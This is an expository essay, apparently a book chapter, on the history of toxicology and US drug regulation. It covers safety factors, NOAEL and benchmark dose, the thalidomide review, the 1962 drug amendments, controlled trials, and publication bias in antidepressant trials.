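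In 1980 the division's veterans spoke frankly about where the figure of 100 came from. Vos said it had seemed so extravagant that they could hardly be wrong by more than that. Woodard thought that they "maybe got the figure first" and justified it afterwards. A colleague had listed about 300 chemicals with an LD50 in animals and some comparable figure for people, and found that the two differed by a factor of about ten on average. They multiplied this by another ten because it was a round number.

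This is weaker support than the usual explanation suggests. If the average difference between people and animals is tenfold, the difference must be larger for many chemicals, and for those the second factor has to make up the shortfall as well as protect sensitive people. Lethal doses may also be a poor guide to the slow damage caused by small doses. Manufacturers complained instead that the margin was unreasonably large. But a fixed rule was practical for the agency, because anyone could apply it and a company that wanted a margin of twenty for its own product had to explain why it deserved an exception. Woodard said that by 1980 toxicologists treated the figure as gospel.

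Dividing the NOAEL by 100 gives the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person can consume every day for life without expected harm. If the NOAEL in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the ADI is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, so a 60-kilogram adult could consume 30 milligrams a day. If bakers used the substance at 100 milligrams per kilogram of bread, that adult would reach the limit by eating 300 grams of bread a day, and a 15-kilogram child by eating 75 grams. Regulators therefore need data on people's diets as well as results from animal studies.

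The division's approach spread abroad partly through a joint expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, on which both Fitzhugh and Oser served. The committee's advice was not binding. Oser once counted about 80 food colours in use across some 30 countries, and no two countries had the same rules. Toxicologists in different countries could agree on how to test a colour even when only some of their governments allowed it.

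The NOAEL has two faults that a company can exploit. First, it can only be one of the doses the experimenter chose. If the doses were 10, 50 and 250 milligrams and harm appeared only at 250, the NOAEL is 50, whether harm begins at 60 or at 240. Second, a small experiment is less likely to detect harm and so tends to give a higher NOAEL, which means that a company that saves money by using fewer animals may get a more generous limit. If a dose harms one animal in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that it will harm none in a group of ten and so look harmless. In a group of fifty, the chance is about half of one per cent.

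The benchmark dose, which the statistician Kenny Crump proposed in 1984, corrects much of this. The toxicologist first chooses a small increase in harm, such as ten extra affected animals in every hundred, then fits a curve to the results at all the doses. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches that increase. Because the curve is uncertain, regulators usually apply their safety margin to the lower end of the plausible range for that dose. Using fewer animals widens the range and reduces its lower end, so a company with a poor experiment gets a stricter limit. Someone still has to decide which effect to count and how large an increase is small enough.

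### What fifty animals can show

Cancer is especially hard to test for, because a risk too small to see in a rat experiment can still matter in a large population. A chemical that gives cancer to one person in a hundred will cause ten thousand cases among a million people. Suppose that it has the same effect in rats, that no rat would get this cancer otherwise, and that an experimenter gives it to fifty of them. Each rat has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the cancer, so the experimenter has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of seeing no tumours.

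One or two tumours would not prove much either, since they might be due to chance. Fisher devised a test for this situation. If five tumours fell at random among a hundred rats, half of them on the chemical, all five would land in the treated half 2.8 per cent of the time. With four tumours the figure is 5.9 per cent. Scientists conventionally require a probability below 5 per cent, so if none of the untreated rats have tumours, at least five of the treated rats must have them. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes.

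| Animals in each group | Chance of no tumours if the true added risk is 1% | Tumours needed, with none in the untreated group | As a share of the treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 4 | 40% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 5 | 25% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 5 | 10% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 5 | 5% |

With fifty rats in a group, the experimenter has a four-in-five chance of getting those five tumours only if the true added risk is at least about 13 per cent. For a risk of 1 per cent, the same chance requires nearly 700 rats in each group. Even more are needed if some untreated rats develop the same tumour, as is often the case.

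Oser had seen the usual group grow from five animals of each sex to ten and then to fifty. He recalled that a two-year rat study once cost as little as $35,000, and by 1988 he estimated that a good one cost about $500,000. He thought it was a delusion that simply adding animals made the result more accurate. Statistically, he was wrong, because going from ten to fifty lets an experimenter detect much smaller risks. But larger groups cannot help if rats respond differently from people. Oser was also sceptical because, he said, he had never seen two good laboratories follow the same guidelines and get exactly the same result.

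Since nobody can afford to test 700 rats at every dose, toxicologists use doses much higher than people would ever encounter, so that any tumours are common enough to count. They then have to judge whether the chemical would also cause cancer at low doses, which the experiment can't show. A company whose product has caused tumours will usually argue, sometimes correctly, that the dose was unrealistic.

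### Teaching the companies

Industry learned much of this from the Division of Pharmacology. The founders of the toxicology group at the chemical company Dow spent weeks there before setting up their own laboratory, as did Henry Smyth, who set up the group that worked for Union Carbide, another chemical company. Oser "practically lived" in the division for about two years, according to Woodard, and a former colleague from the division set up a laboratory at Eastman Kodak. The owner of another contract laboratory used to telephone the division for help designing experiments.

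Before Congress required tests of food additives, some manufacturers came in to ask what they should do. Three or four of the staff decided on the experiments together. The company often returned with preliminary results and asked for more guidance before submitting final ones. Makers of medicines asked less often, because they knew more about animal experiments than food companies did.

The division taught commercial laboratories how to design a toxicity study, but the laboratories already had some of the skills to carry one out. Woodard's claim that some famous industrial toxicologists "didn't know the first thing about toxicology" before visiting the division therefore goes too far. Oser's laboratory had been feeding rats since the 1920s to measure the vitamins in food, and its staff knew a great deal about breeding and diets. By his account, FDA had to buy rats from the lowest bidder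 and had a lot of trouble with them.

Advice in person had drawbacks. It depended on who was in the office, and Vos recalled chemists who interrupted every thirty seconds to ask what kind of animal he was talking about. Woodard and Calvery had published a first outline of suitable experiments in 1943. Lehman now got his colleagues to write up the methods in full, in articles published in 1949 and 1955 and a 1959 book that people in industry called "the Bible". Much of the work appeared in the little-known journal of the Association of Food and Drug Officials. Lehman told visitors to subscribe, and its circulation rose quickly.

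Oser, who opposed publication, feared that a method printed by the government would become fixed as law while the science was still changing. His concern had some merit, because companies with a list of tests have little reason to look for harms the list doesn't cover. Without published methods, though, a company could not know in advance what FDA would accept, and an outsider could not tell whether FDA was treating two companies alike.

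Knowing the methods also gave the staff authority in disputes. Around 1955 they found a bad batch of a pituitary hormone made by the drug company Parke-Davis. The company said the staff did not know how to do the assay, but they stood by their result. As Woodard remembered it, Parke-Davis settled out of court, dismissed its own assay group and reorganised the work. Fitzhugh described meetings at which Commissioner Crawford let company representatives talk, asked his own scientists whether the substance was safe, and then told the representatives that the toxicologist had spoken.

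The arrangement carried a risk that staff who had helped design a company's study, and had followed it for two years, would find it awkward to reject the result. None of the four mentioned this as a problem in FDA's 1980 oral history. They remembered the companies' visits as a sign of respect.

### Britain's reluctant testers

British scientists argued for years over whether such tests were worth doing. After the Second World War, manufacturers were adding new chemicals to food and household goods, and many asked the government for advice on safety. In 1947 the publicly funded Medical Research Council set up a Toxicology Research Unit under John Barnes, a pathologist who had studied poisons for the military. Coles describes how Barnes, with support from his former supervisor, stopped the unit from becoming a testing laboratory. Barnes did not consider toxicology a discipline of its own, and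 he wanted his staff to use biochemistry and physiology to find out how poisons act in the body.

A government committee under the anatomist Solly Zuckerman looked into the question between 1948 and 1950. Drawing on visits to the FDA, it drafted a recommendation for a central scientific organisation to coordinate routine testing, but withdrew it at the last minute because there were too few scientists and too little money. It suggested instead that government and industry share the cost.

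Alastair Frazer, a professor at Birmingham, published the first British list of tests in 1952. He wanted short and long feeding studies over several generations, in more than one species, followed by trials on human volunteers. Barnes and his colleague Frank Denz replied in 1954 with a long critique. They argued that experimenters chose rats because the animals were cheap and convenient, and had little evidence for preferring any particular second species. Impurities in the chemical varied between manufacturers, and in a long study it was hard to tell poisoning from old age. They also argued that uniform laboratory animals could not represent people of different ages and states of nutrition, and that no practical experiment would reveal a very rare reaction.

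Nearly all of these objections were sound, and the arithmetic of small groups supports the last one. Frazer accepted that testing could not guarantee safety, but replied that practically nothing came with a complete guarantee. This was the better answer for a minister who had to decide about a new additive within a year or two. Barnes could explain what was wrong with a feeding study, but the research he preferred would take far longer and could not yet predict which chemicals were harmful. By 1958 two official bodies had published their own lists, the first of them eight years after Lehman's.

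Britain still had no laboratory to do toxicology for companies without their own. In 1961 the government and industry jointly opened one, the British Industrial Biological Research Association (BIBRA), which did both routine testing and research. McClellan writes in *The Legacy of Leon Golberg (1915–1987)* that BIBRA was meant to be an impartial forum where industry, government and universities could discuss toxicology.

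Barnes protected his scientists' freedom to choose their own problems, but the dull work of testing still had to be done. In Britain, industry did it, owned the results and could keep them confidential. American companies also paid for their own tests, but they had to deal with public scientists who ran feeding studies themselves and knew what could go wrong in them. Barnes was only partly responsible for this difference, because the government did not want to pay for a testing laboratory even if he had been willing to run one.

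Leon Golberg, BIBRA's first director, later led the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, which American chemical companies created in the 1970s and funded through membership fees. Its rules required it to publish all its findings without letting the companies review them first. When rats that inhaled formaldehyde developed nasal tumours, Golberg asked McClellan to lead a team to check the work, and then told the government, the companies and the public at the same time. McClellan later became the institute's president, so he is not a neutral source. Still, Golberg's sponsors had agreed in advance to give up the power that Kehoe's sponsors had to comment on manuscripts before publication.

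### A profession with many employers

For years, the leading industrial toxicologists met privately in a group they called the Tox Roundtable. They exchanged advice on breeding animals and designing experiments, and never invited government scientists. Oser urged them to hold an open conference as well, and he traced the Society of Toxicology to the meetings that followed. According to its *Mission & Principles*, the society dates from 1961 and draws its members from universities, government and industry. It made Lehman its first honorary president. Its president, Harold Hodge of the University of Rochester, had often visited the division.

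The Society of Toxicology had 161 members in 1961 and more than 3,100 by its 31st annual meeting, as Clemmitt reports in *Public, Private Health Concerns Spur Rapid Progress In Toxicology*. Its *SOT 2027 Fact Sheet Infographic* puts the number at over 8,000. The American College of Toxicology followed in 1977 and started a journal in 1982, according to its *History of ACT*.

Specialist journals met a need for somewhere to publish studies that found no harm. Oser remembered how hard it was to publish a study in which the animals stayed healthy, because editors found such studies uninteresting. But regulators need to know about them, and other toxicologists need to see them to judge whether they were good enough to detect harm. Golberg edited one of the new journals, *Food and Cosmetics Toxicology*, from 1963.

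In 1979 toxicologists founded the American Board of Toxicology, which certifies people who pass its examination. Haws (2025), in *SOT and ACT Release the 12th Triennial Toxicology*, reports that certification seems to raise a toxicologist's pay. Toxicologists keep their certification when they change jobs, so they depend a little less on any one employer's opinion of them.

Genetic toxicology offered a much faster kind of test. In the early 1970s the biochemist Bruce Ames developed one using bacteria that could not make a nutrient they needed. If a chemical damaged their DNA, some of them regained the ability by mutation and grew into visible colonies within days. Because mutations can lead to cancer, many people hoped that such tests would replace two-year rat studies. In 1987 government scientists compared four of the tests with the rat and mouse results for 73 chemicals. Each test matched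 the animal results for only about 60 per cent of the chemicals, and combining the tests hardly helped. They were useful for deciding which chemicals to study first, but could not replace the animal studies.

That comparison came from the National Toxicology Program, which the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, established in November 1978. *Commemorating Toxicology at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences* (Bucher and Birnbaum, 2016) explains that its first director, David Rall, wanted it to be independent of the companies whose products it tested and of any single regulatory agency. It brought together toxicologists from four parts of the government and took over the National Cancer Institute's programme of cancer tests in rats and mice. Using public money, its staff choose the chemicals, design the studies, carry them out in government laboratories or through contractors,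 and publish the results. They therefore control five of the six tasks of evaluation but cannot decide whether a company may sell anything.

From 1983 the programme's scientists sorted their conclusions into standard categories. McGovern (2004), in *National Toxicology Program*, lists four that run from "clear evidence" of harm to "no evidence", and a fifth for an "inadequate study". The fifth category stops anyone from presenting a bad experiment as proof of safety. The programme's main limitation was its capacity. By 2016 it had studied more than 2,800 substances, while estimates put the number of chemicals in commerce in the tens of thousands. Public testing on this scale could check some of the chemicals that worried people most, but it could not replace testing by companies.

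Most toxicologists work outside government. In June 2020 the Society of Toxicology counted 27.1 per cent of its members in industry, 25.8 per cent in universities, 12.2 per cent in consulting, 11.6 per cent in government and 4.0 per cent in contract laboratories. Consultants and contract laboratories also get much of their work from companies. Kurath and Maasen (2006), in *Toxicology as a nanoscience?*, interviewed fifteen leading researchers in Europe and the United States and described a field that relies on funding from industry and government, which in turn rely on it for usable results.

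Training is another weak point. Regulatory toxicology was the largest specialism in the profession's 2024 salary survey, with 14.9 per cent of respondents, but the Society of Toxicology's *Careers in Regulatory Toxicology* acknowledges that graduate programmes usually leave it out. Many people have to learn it at work, as Laug and his colleagues did, but more of them now learn it from a company than from a regulator. Government jobs are also not always secure. In November 2025 the Society of Toxicology (2025) announced a hardship fund for members who had lost work, and attributed the job losses to changes in government and the economy.

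## How did drug review become a profession?

Toxicologists could tell FDA what a drug did to rats and dogs, but somebody also had to judge whether it was fit for patients. In 1960 about a dozen physicians did this for the whole United States, and several worked half-time. By the early 1970s FDA had specialised review teams, a legal standard of proof, and the controlled clinical trial as the accepted way to meet that standard.

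### Sixty days to object

Under the 1938 law that followed the Elixir deaths, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to test its safety and send FDA the results in a "new drug application". If FDA did not object within sixty days, the company could start selling. A reviewer who needed more time had to write to the company explaining what was missing, and the sixty days began again when the company resubmitted.

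Frances Kelsey joined the agency as a medical officer in August 1960. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, she recalled that on the fifty-ninth day somebody would check that a letter had gone out for any application that worried a reviewer, because a drug could reach the market if the agency forgot to send one. She had heard that this had once happened.

According to FDA's history of its drug centre, the division received more than 1,200 applications in the first year of the 1938 law and approved over 7,000 under Ralph Smith, who ran the new-drug section from about 1950 until the mid-1960s. In 1955 a committee of industry and consumer leaders recommended at least tripling FDA's staff. But the pay was low and many physicians disliked desk work, so FDA relied partly on young doctors who were building up a practice in town and could spare half a day. Others left for drug companies, which wanted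 the same skills.

A chemist reviewed how the company made the drug, a pharmacologist reviewed the animal studies, and a medical officer reviewed the trials in patients. They belonged to separate units, and the pharmacologists worked in another building. Kelsey, who had a doctorate in pharmacology as well as a medical degree, was shocked by how poor some of the clinical studies were.

### Thalidomide

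In September 1960 Kelsey's supervisors gave her an application from the William Merrell Company of Cincinnati for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. She was the newest reviewer, and they thought the application would be easy to review.

All three reviewers found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original research. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might be why large doses did them no harm. Kelsey thought that many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were testimonials rather than studies. FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete. Merrell sent more information, but the reviewers still found it inadequate.

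Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but did not mention it until she asked. Kelsey reasoned that if taking the drug for a few months could damage an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Other drugs had recently injured newborn babies, and she had studied the effects of quinine on embryos. Merrell had tested thalidomide only in late pregnancy. The company offered to print a warning on the label but would not do a longer study, and Murray complained that it was missing the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best.

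On 30 November 1961 Murray told FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey had not predicted that children would be born without arms or legs, and she admitted that she was very surprised. She had objected that nobody had shown the drug to be safe in pregnancy, which was enough to refuse it because the law put the burden of proof on the company. She was also lucky that the application was not better. She suspected that Merrell had prepared it carelessly because it expected no difficulty, and a better one might have got through before the news arrived from Germany.

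FDA kept thalidomide off the market, but Merrell gave more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for "investigational use", which the law hardly controlled. The company told many of them that approval was imminent and that they need not bother much with records. Its application named only thirty or forty investigators, and these were the doctors Merrell warned in December 1961. FDA did not get the full list of doctors until April 1962. About 20,000 Americans took the drug, according to Asterisk. FDA traced seventeen children with deformities in the United States, and about half of their mothers had taken thalidomide obtained abroad. Kelsey doubted that this was the true total, since nobody could count the miscarriages.

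### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story, and in October President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The table compares the earlier law with the amendments and the regulations FDA issued under them in 1963.

| | 1938 law | 1962 amendments |
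|---|---|---|
| If FDA does nothing | Company may sell after sixty days | Company may not sell |
| What the company must show | Safety | Safety and efficacy |
| Evidence that the drug works | Not required by statute | "Adequate and well-controlled" studies |
| Trials in people before approval | Almost no federal control | Company must first send FDA its animal results and trial plan, and must report alarming side effects |
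| Patients' consent | Not required | Required, with some exceptions |

Senator Jacob Javits added the consent requirement at the last minute, after asking whether people knew when they were taking an experimental drug. Many of the women who took thalidomide had not known the drug was experimental.

FDA's reviewers had begun to consider whether drugs worked before the 1962 law made efficacy a requirement, because they could not otherwise decide how much harm was acceptable. A drug that sometimes damages the liver may be worth taking for pneumonia but not for a cold, and it isn't worth taking for either if it doesn't work. Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, concludes that the law mainly legitimised what officials were already doing. But after it passed, companies could dispute only the evidence, and could no longer object that efficacy was a matter for doctors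 and outside FDA's authority.

### Where the controlled trial came from

Congress did not say exactly what made a study "adequate and well-controlled". Academic physicians and statisticians had been working on the problem for about thirty years.

Harry Gold, a pharmacologist at Cornell's medical college in New York, studied xanthines, drugs that doctors prescribed for the chest pain of angina. Patients often felt better after taking them, but angina varies from week to week, and people who expect relief may report it. Gold gave his patients xanthines at some times and milk sugar tablets at others, without telling them which was which. In 1937 he and his colleagues reported that the drugs relieved the pain no better than the sugar did. Gold also came to insist that the doctor who questioned the patient should not know which tablet the patient had taken, since a doctor's hopes for a drug can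 influence the patient's answers. Researchers call a trial with both precautions "double-blind".

In 1954 Louis Lasagna, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and others reported that injections of salt water relieved some patients' pain after surgery. A doctor who gave a new painkiller to every patient and counted those who improved would therefore credit the drug with relief that salt water could also have produced. That year Lasagna set up a division of clinical pharmacology, the study of drugs in people, at Johns Hopkins University. He later told Kefauver's committee that companies should have to supply proper evidence that their drugs worked.

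Statisticians contributed a fair way to choose which patients got the drug. When doctors choose, they may give it to the patients they think will benefit, who might have recovered anyway. Ronald Fisher had solved a similar problem in farming experiments by assigning fertilisers to plots of land at random. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill used this method in a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948. The trial randomly assigned 55 patients to the drug and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone. After six months, four patients in the first group and fourteen in the second had died. If streptomycin had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than once in a hundred trials.

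FDA adopted these ideas and recruited people who held them. It appointed its first advisory committee to help carry out the 1962 law, with Walter Modell of Cornell, a colleague of Gold's, as chairman. In 1970 it issued regulations that defined an adequate study. The company had to state the study's aims, explain how it chose the patients, compare the drug with a control, take steps to reduce bias and analyse the results statistically. In practice FDA usually wanted a randomised, double-blind comparison with a placebo, though it accepted other comparisons where that design was impractical or unethical.

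### Three thousand old drugs

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. FDA did not have enough staff to re-examine them, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to do it. In the Drug Efficacy Study, the academy's panels of outside experts assessed over 3,000 products and more than 16,000 claims about what they treated. The panels delivered their last report in 1969, and FDA then had to act on their verdicts one product at a time. By 1984 FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending.

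Nearly a third of these products failed. A drug could fail because its maker had not produced adequate evidence, even if nobody had proved it useless. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years, apparently with satisfaction. One was Panalba, Upjohn's popular mixture of two antibiotics. When the FDA moved to withdraw it, Upjohn went to court and pointed to its wide use. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and acceptance by the medical profession were not, on their own, substantial evidence that a drug worked. Companies could no longer rely on doctors' experience, which had been the main evidence for most medicines.

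The study also shows how slow the review of products already on sale can be. Some ineffective drugs stayed on the market for more than twenty years after Congress required proof of effectiveness. A company with a new drug loses money while it waits for a decision, but the maker of an old drug can keep selling it while the dispute continues.

### How a review works

The work soon became too much for part-time doctors. In July 1966 FDA's commissioner swore in 65 physicians at once. The agency reorganised its reviewers into divisions, each responsible for certain diseases or types of drug, and began to bring together the physicians, pharmacologists and chemists who worked on each group of drugs. Thalidomide's application had filled four volumes, each about the size of a city telephone directory, while Kelsey later saw applications that filled 150 to 200 volumes.

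A review now begins years before a company applies for approval to sell a drug. A company with a new antidepressant, for example, first sends FDA its animal results and a plan for testing the drug in people. If FDA does not stop the trial within thirty days, the company may go ahead. The old rule that silence means consent still applies to starting a trial, but no longer to selling a drug.

After some small trials, the company meets FDA to discuss the large ones that will decide whether the drug is approved. They discuss how many patients to include, what to compare the drug with and, most importantly, the primary outcome, which is the result they will use to judge success. For an antidepressant, this might be the change in a depression score after eight weeks. If the company could choose the outcome afterwards, it could measure twenty things and report the best. Even if the drug were useless,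 there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of twenty independent measurements would look statistically significant (1 − 0.95^20). A company that doesn't consult FDA risks rejection. Asterisk recounts that the biotechnology company Genentech didn't ask in 1982 whether its outcome was acceptable, and was shocked when FDA rejected the product.

The company then runs the trials and submits the results, usually including electronic records for each patient. FDA's statisticians use these records to repeat the main analysis and try others. The choice of analysis can change the result. Suppose 100 patients take the drug and 100 take a placebo, and 40 in each group recover. Thirty patients on the drug and ten on the placebo stopped early because of side effects, and none of them recovered. If the company counts only the patients who finished, the drug seems to work better, with 40 recoveries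 out of 70 (57 per cent) against 40 out of 90 (44 per cent). If it counts everyone, the two groups did equally well. A statistician with the patients' records can do both calculations without the company's help.

Other specialists review the rest. A physician weighs the drug's benefits against its side effects, a toxicologist assesses the animal studies, a clinical pharmacologist examines the dose and how the body handles the drug, and a chemist checks the manufacturing. Each writes a separate assessment, so a senior official who disagrees with one has to do so on the record.

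These specialists don't always apply the same standards. David Jacobson-Kram became head of toxicology for new drugs in 2003, after fifteen years at a contract laboratory. In FDA's *Oral History Interview with David Jacobson-Kram* (2014), he said that some divisions demanded huge amounts of data while others were more flexible. Companies sometimes sent the same drug to two or three divisions, for different diseases, and one would allow a trial in healthy volunteers while another refused it on the same evidence. He wanted to move all the toxicologists into their own office, so that they would think of themselves as toxicologists first and members of a division second. Chemists and clinical pharmacologists already had such offices, but he met too much resistance to create one for toxicologists. He also told his staff not to request an animal study unless its result could change what they did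 about the drug.

For a difficult or unusual drug, FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The vote is not binding, and in 2021 FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its advisers' view. FDA either approves a drug, with agreed wording for the label, or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong. Senior officials can also overrule FDA's own reviewers. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, approved Exondys, a treatment for muscular dystrophy, although her staff objected that there was little evidence of benefit.

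European regulators have relied more on companies' own analyses. According to EMA (2022), the European Medicines Agency's expert committee based its clinical assessments mainly on companies' summaries and study reports. In the example above, a European assessor could ask for the missing patients' records but would not normally have them. In September 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies could voluntarily submit patient-level data. EMA's *Clinical study data pilot* (2024) counted nine applications by that November, and the agency has since extended the pilot "until further notice", as Pink Sheet reported. The European Commission has also proposed that companies routinely submit such data with new applications, according to the EMA's interim report on the pilot. Nine applications are too few to show how often such data would change assessors' conclusions, and a company that knows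 its data are weak is unlikely to volunteer.

### A test on antidepressants

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs at FDA, found a way to measure how much difference outside review makes. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for the same trials. Because the companies' trials were the same, any difference between the reviews and the journals had to come from what happened to the results afterwards.

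FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials that FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and his colleagues thought made them look positive, and 3 were reported as negative or questionable. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought that 48 of them, or 94 per cent, had succeeded.

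The journals also made the drugs look more effective to doctors than they were, although the drugs did work on average. Researchers often express a drug's effect as the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' scores vary). For these antidepressants the effect was 0.31 in FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug did better than 62 per cent of patients on placebo in FDA's data, and 66 per cent in the journals.

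Unlike a journal's readers, FDA knew about every trial, because companies had to report them all to get approval. It also had the plans in advance, so it could see when a company changed the primary outcome. Knowing about every trial matters because FDA has usually wanted two positive ones. If each trial of a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of favouring it by luck, a company that runs two trials has only about a 0.06 per cent chance of getting two positive results. If it runs ten and shows only the best two, the chance rises to 2.5 per cent, some forty times higher.

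Turner and his colleagues treated FDA's reading as correct, so their study could not measure how often FDA was wrong. A negative trial may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. They could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them, but the published record was misleading either way. FDA had more complete knowledge, but this did little to help doctors who read only the journals.

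In their follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published all of them. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were reported accurately, six did not appear, and two appeared in a single paper with a positive conclusion. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11 to 47 per cent. Journals exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05, down from 0.10, and the exaggeration disappeared when they included only the doses that FDA had clearly approved.

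The paper that combined two negative trials shows how much a result can depend on the analysis. The company had planned to use the last recorded score for patients who dropped out. The paper used a different statistical method and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

Another drug, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones. FDA knew about all seven when it approved the drug in 2011, but only the two positive trials appeared in journals. There was a case for approval, since three of the negative trials had tested only doses below the 40 milligrams used in the positive ones, but a doctor could not weigh that argument without knowing that the negative trials existed.

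Reporting may have improved because in 2005 medical journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and in 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials. But drug companies also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants in those years, so these figures cannot show how much the rules helped.

### Reputation and its critics

In 1937 fruit growers stopped FDA's research on lead by complaining to a congressman. Drug companies had far more money, yet for decades they failed to weaken drug review. Carpenter (2010) argues in *Reputation and Power* that FDA's power came mainly from its reputation, meaning what Congress, the courts, scientists, companies, patients and others believe about its competence, fairness and concern for the people it affects. Politicians take a risk when they attack an agency that voters trust to keep them safe. A company that doubts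 the agency's judgement may still obey it, because doctors and investors believe the agency. In 1987 a hint that FDA's advisers had doubts about a Genentech drug cut the company's market value by a quarter, according to the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*.

On this account, FDA officials adopted clinical pharmacology's standards as well as its method, and built a network of people in universities and companies who shared those standards. As Melnick summarises the argument, companies such as Merck that did the kind of research FDA respected got quicker approvals and learned to drop weak drugs before applying. Carpenter also rejects the usual story that disasters produced the drug laws. FDA officials and their allies had wanted the 1962 powers before thalidomide, and Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post* when the bill needed support.

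This seriously challenges the idea that industries generally capture their regulators. But reputation cannot be the whole explanation. It helped FDA win and keep legal powers, but it was not a substitute for them. Despite its reputation, FDA has had little control over GRAS ingredients, because the law lets companies decide for themselves which ingredients qualify. And Kelsey was an unknown newcomer when she held up thalidomide. She could do so because the 1938 law let FDA object and her superiors supported her.

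Henry Miller, who worked at FDA for about fifteen years, thinks Carpenter is too kind to officials. In *Drug Kingpin*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that they also seek bigger budgets and more responsibilities, and that they fear one kind of mistake much more than the other. If a reviewer approves a dangerous drug, the victims are visible and Congress may hold hearings. If the reviewer delays a good drug, patients who die without it rarely know about the delay. A regulator who cares about reputation will therefore be too cautious. This fits Carpenter's theory better than Miller suggests, because an agency protecting its reputation would give less weight to harm that its audiences don't see. In the 1980s people with AIDS made the harm from delay highly visible, and FDA gave patients earlier access to experimental drugs. A former FDA employee, reviewing Carpenter's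 book for Asterisk, writes that in recent years the agency has reviewed drugs faster than any other in the world.

Miller also doubts that the reviewers need to work for FDA. Between 1992 and 1994 the agency paid the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit consulting company, to review five requests to change existing approvals. Mitre reached the same recommendation as FDA's staff every time, in two to four months and for $20,000 to $70,000 each. These five requests are a weak test of whether outsiders could handle a new and disputed drug. But we would expect this agreement if drug review had become a profession, with methods that trained people could apply under another employer.

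Melnick finds the theory better at explaining FDA's rise than the decline Carpenter described in 2010. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006. During those years evidence grew that Vioxx, a painkiller FDA had approved, caused heart attacks, and the drug came off the market in 2004. Melnick traces part of the problem to the profession. The clinical pharmacologists who ran drug review trusted controlled trials and had less respect for the epidemiologists who tracked patients after approval. The pharmacologists had staked their reputation on the drugs they approved, so they were reluctant to admit a mistake and usually preferred changing a drug's label to withdrawing it.

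## Why did evaluators gain more power over drugs than over chemicals?

By the late 1970s, toxicologists at FDA and EPA used much the same methods and often had the same training. A two-year feeding study, for example, works the same way whether the rats are eating a sweetener, a weedkiller or a solvent. But if a study was missing, FDA could keep a new drug off the market, while EPA could do little about a solvent already on sale unless it first found grounds for concern.

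The burden of proof matters so much because toxicity studies are often inconclusive. Even a study with fifty treated rats will often miss a small cancer risk. An inconclusive result keeps a product off the market if the company has to show safety, but leaves it on sale if officials have to show harm. Robert Kehoe had argued that leaded petrol should stay on sale until somebody proved it dangerous, and in 1976 Congress applied a similar rule to most industrial chemicals.

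| Product | Who must prove what | Before or after sale | If data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug (US) | Company: the drug is safe and works | Before | No sale |
| Food additive (US) | Company: reasonable certainty of no harm | Before | No sale |
| GRAS ingredient (US) | Company, to its own satisfaction: experts generally accept the use as safe | Before, with no official check | Company can sell until FDA notices and objects |
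| Pesticide (US) | Company: no unreasonable harm, allowing for benefits | Before, and again at periodic reviews | No sale, though EPA may allow it while the company finishes some studies |
| Industrial chemical (US, 1976–2016) | EPA: unreasonable risk | Mostly after | Sale usually continues |
| Industrial chemical (US, since 2016) | EPA: a finding on each new chemical, and unreasonable risk for old ones | Before for new, after for old | EPA can order tests, and can restrict a new chemical meanwhile |
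| Industrial chemical (EU) | Company: data on hazards. Officials: unacceptable risk, if they want restrictions | Data before, restrictions usually after | No sale, on paper |

### Cancer and the Delaney clause

Until 1958 a food manufacturer could use a new preservative unless FDA showed it was harmful. The Food Additives Amendment of that year required companies to get approval first. It also contained a clause named after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led hearings on chemicals in food. The Delaney clause forbade FDA to approve any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals.

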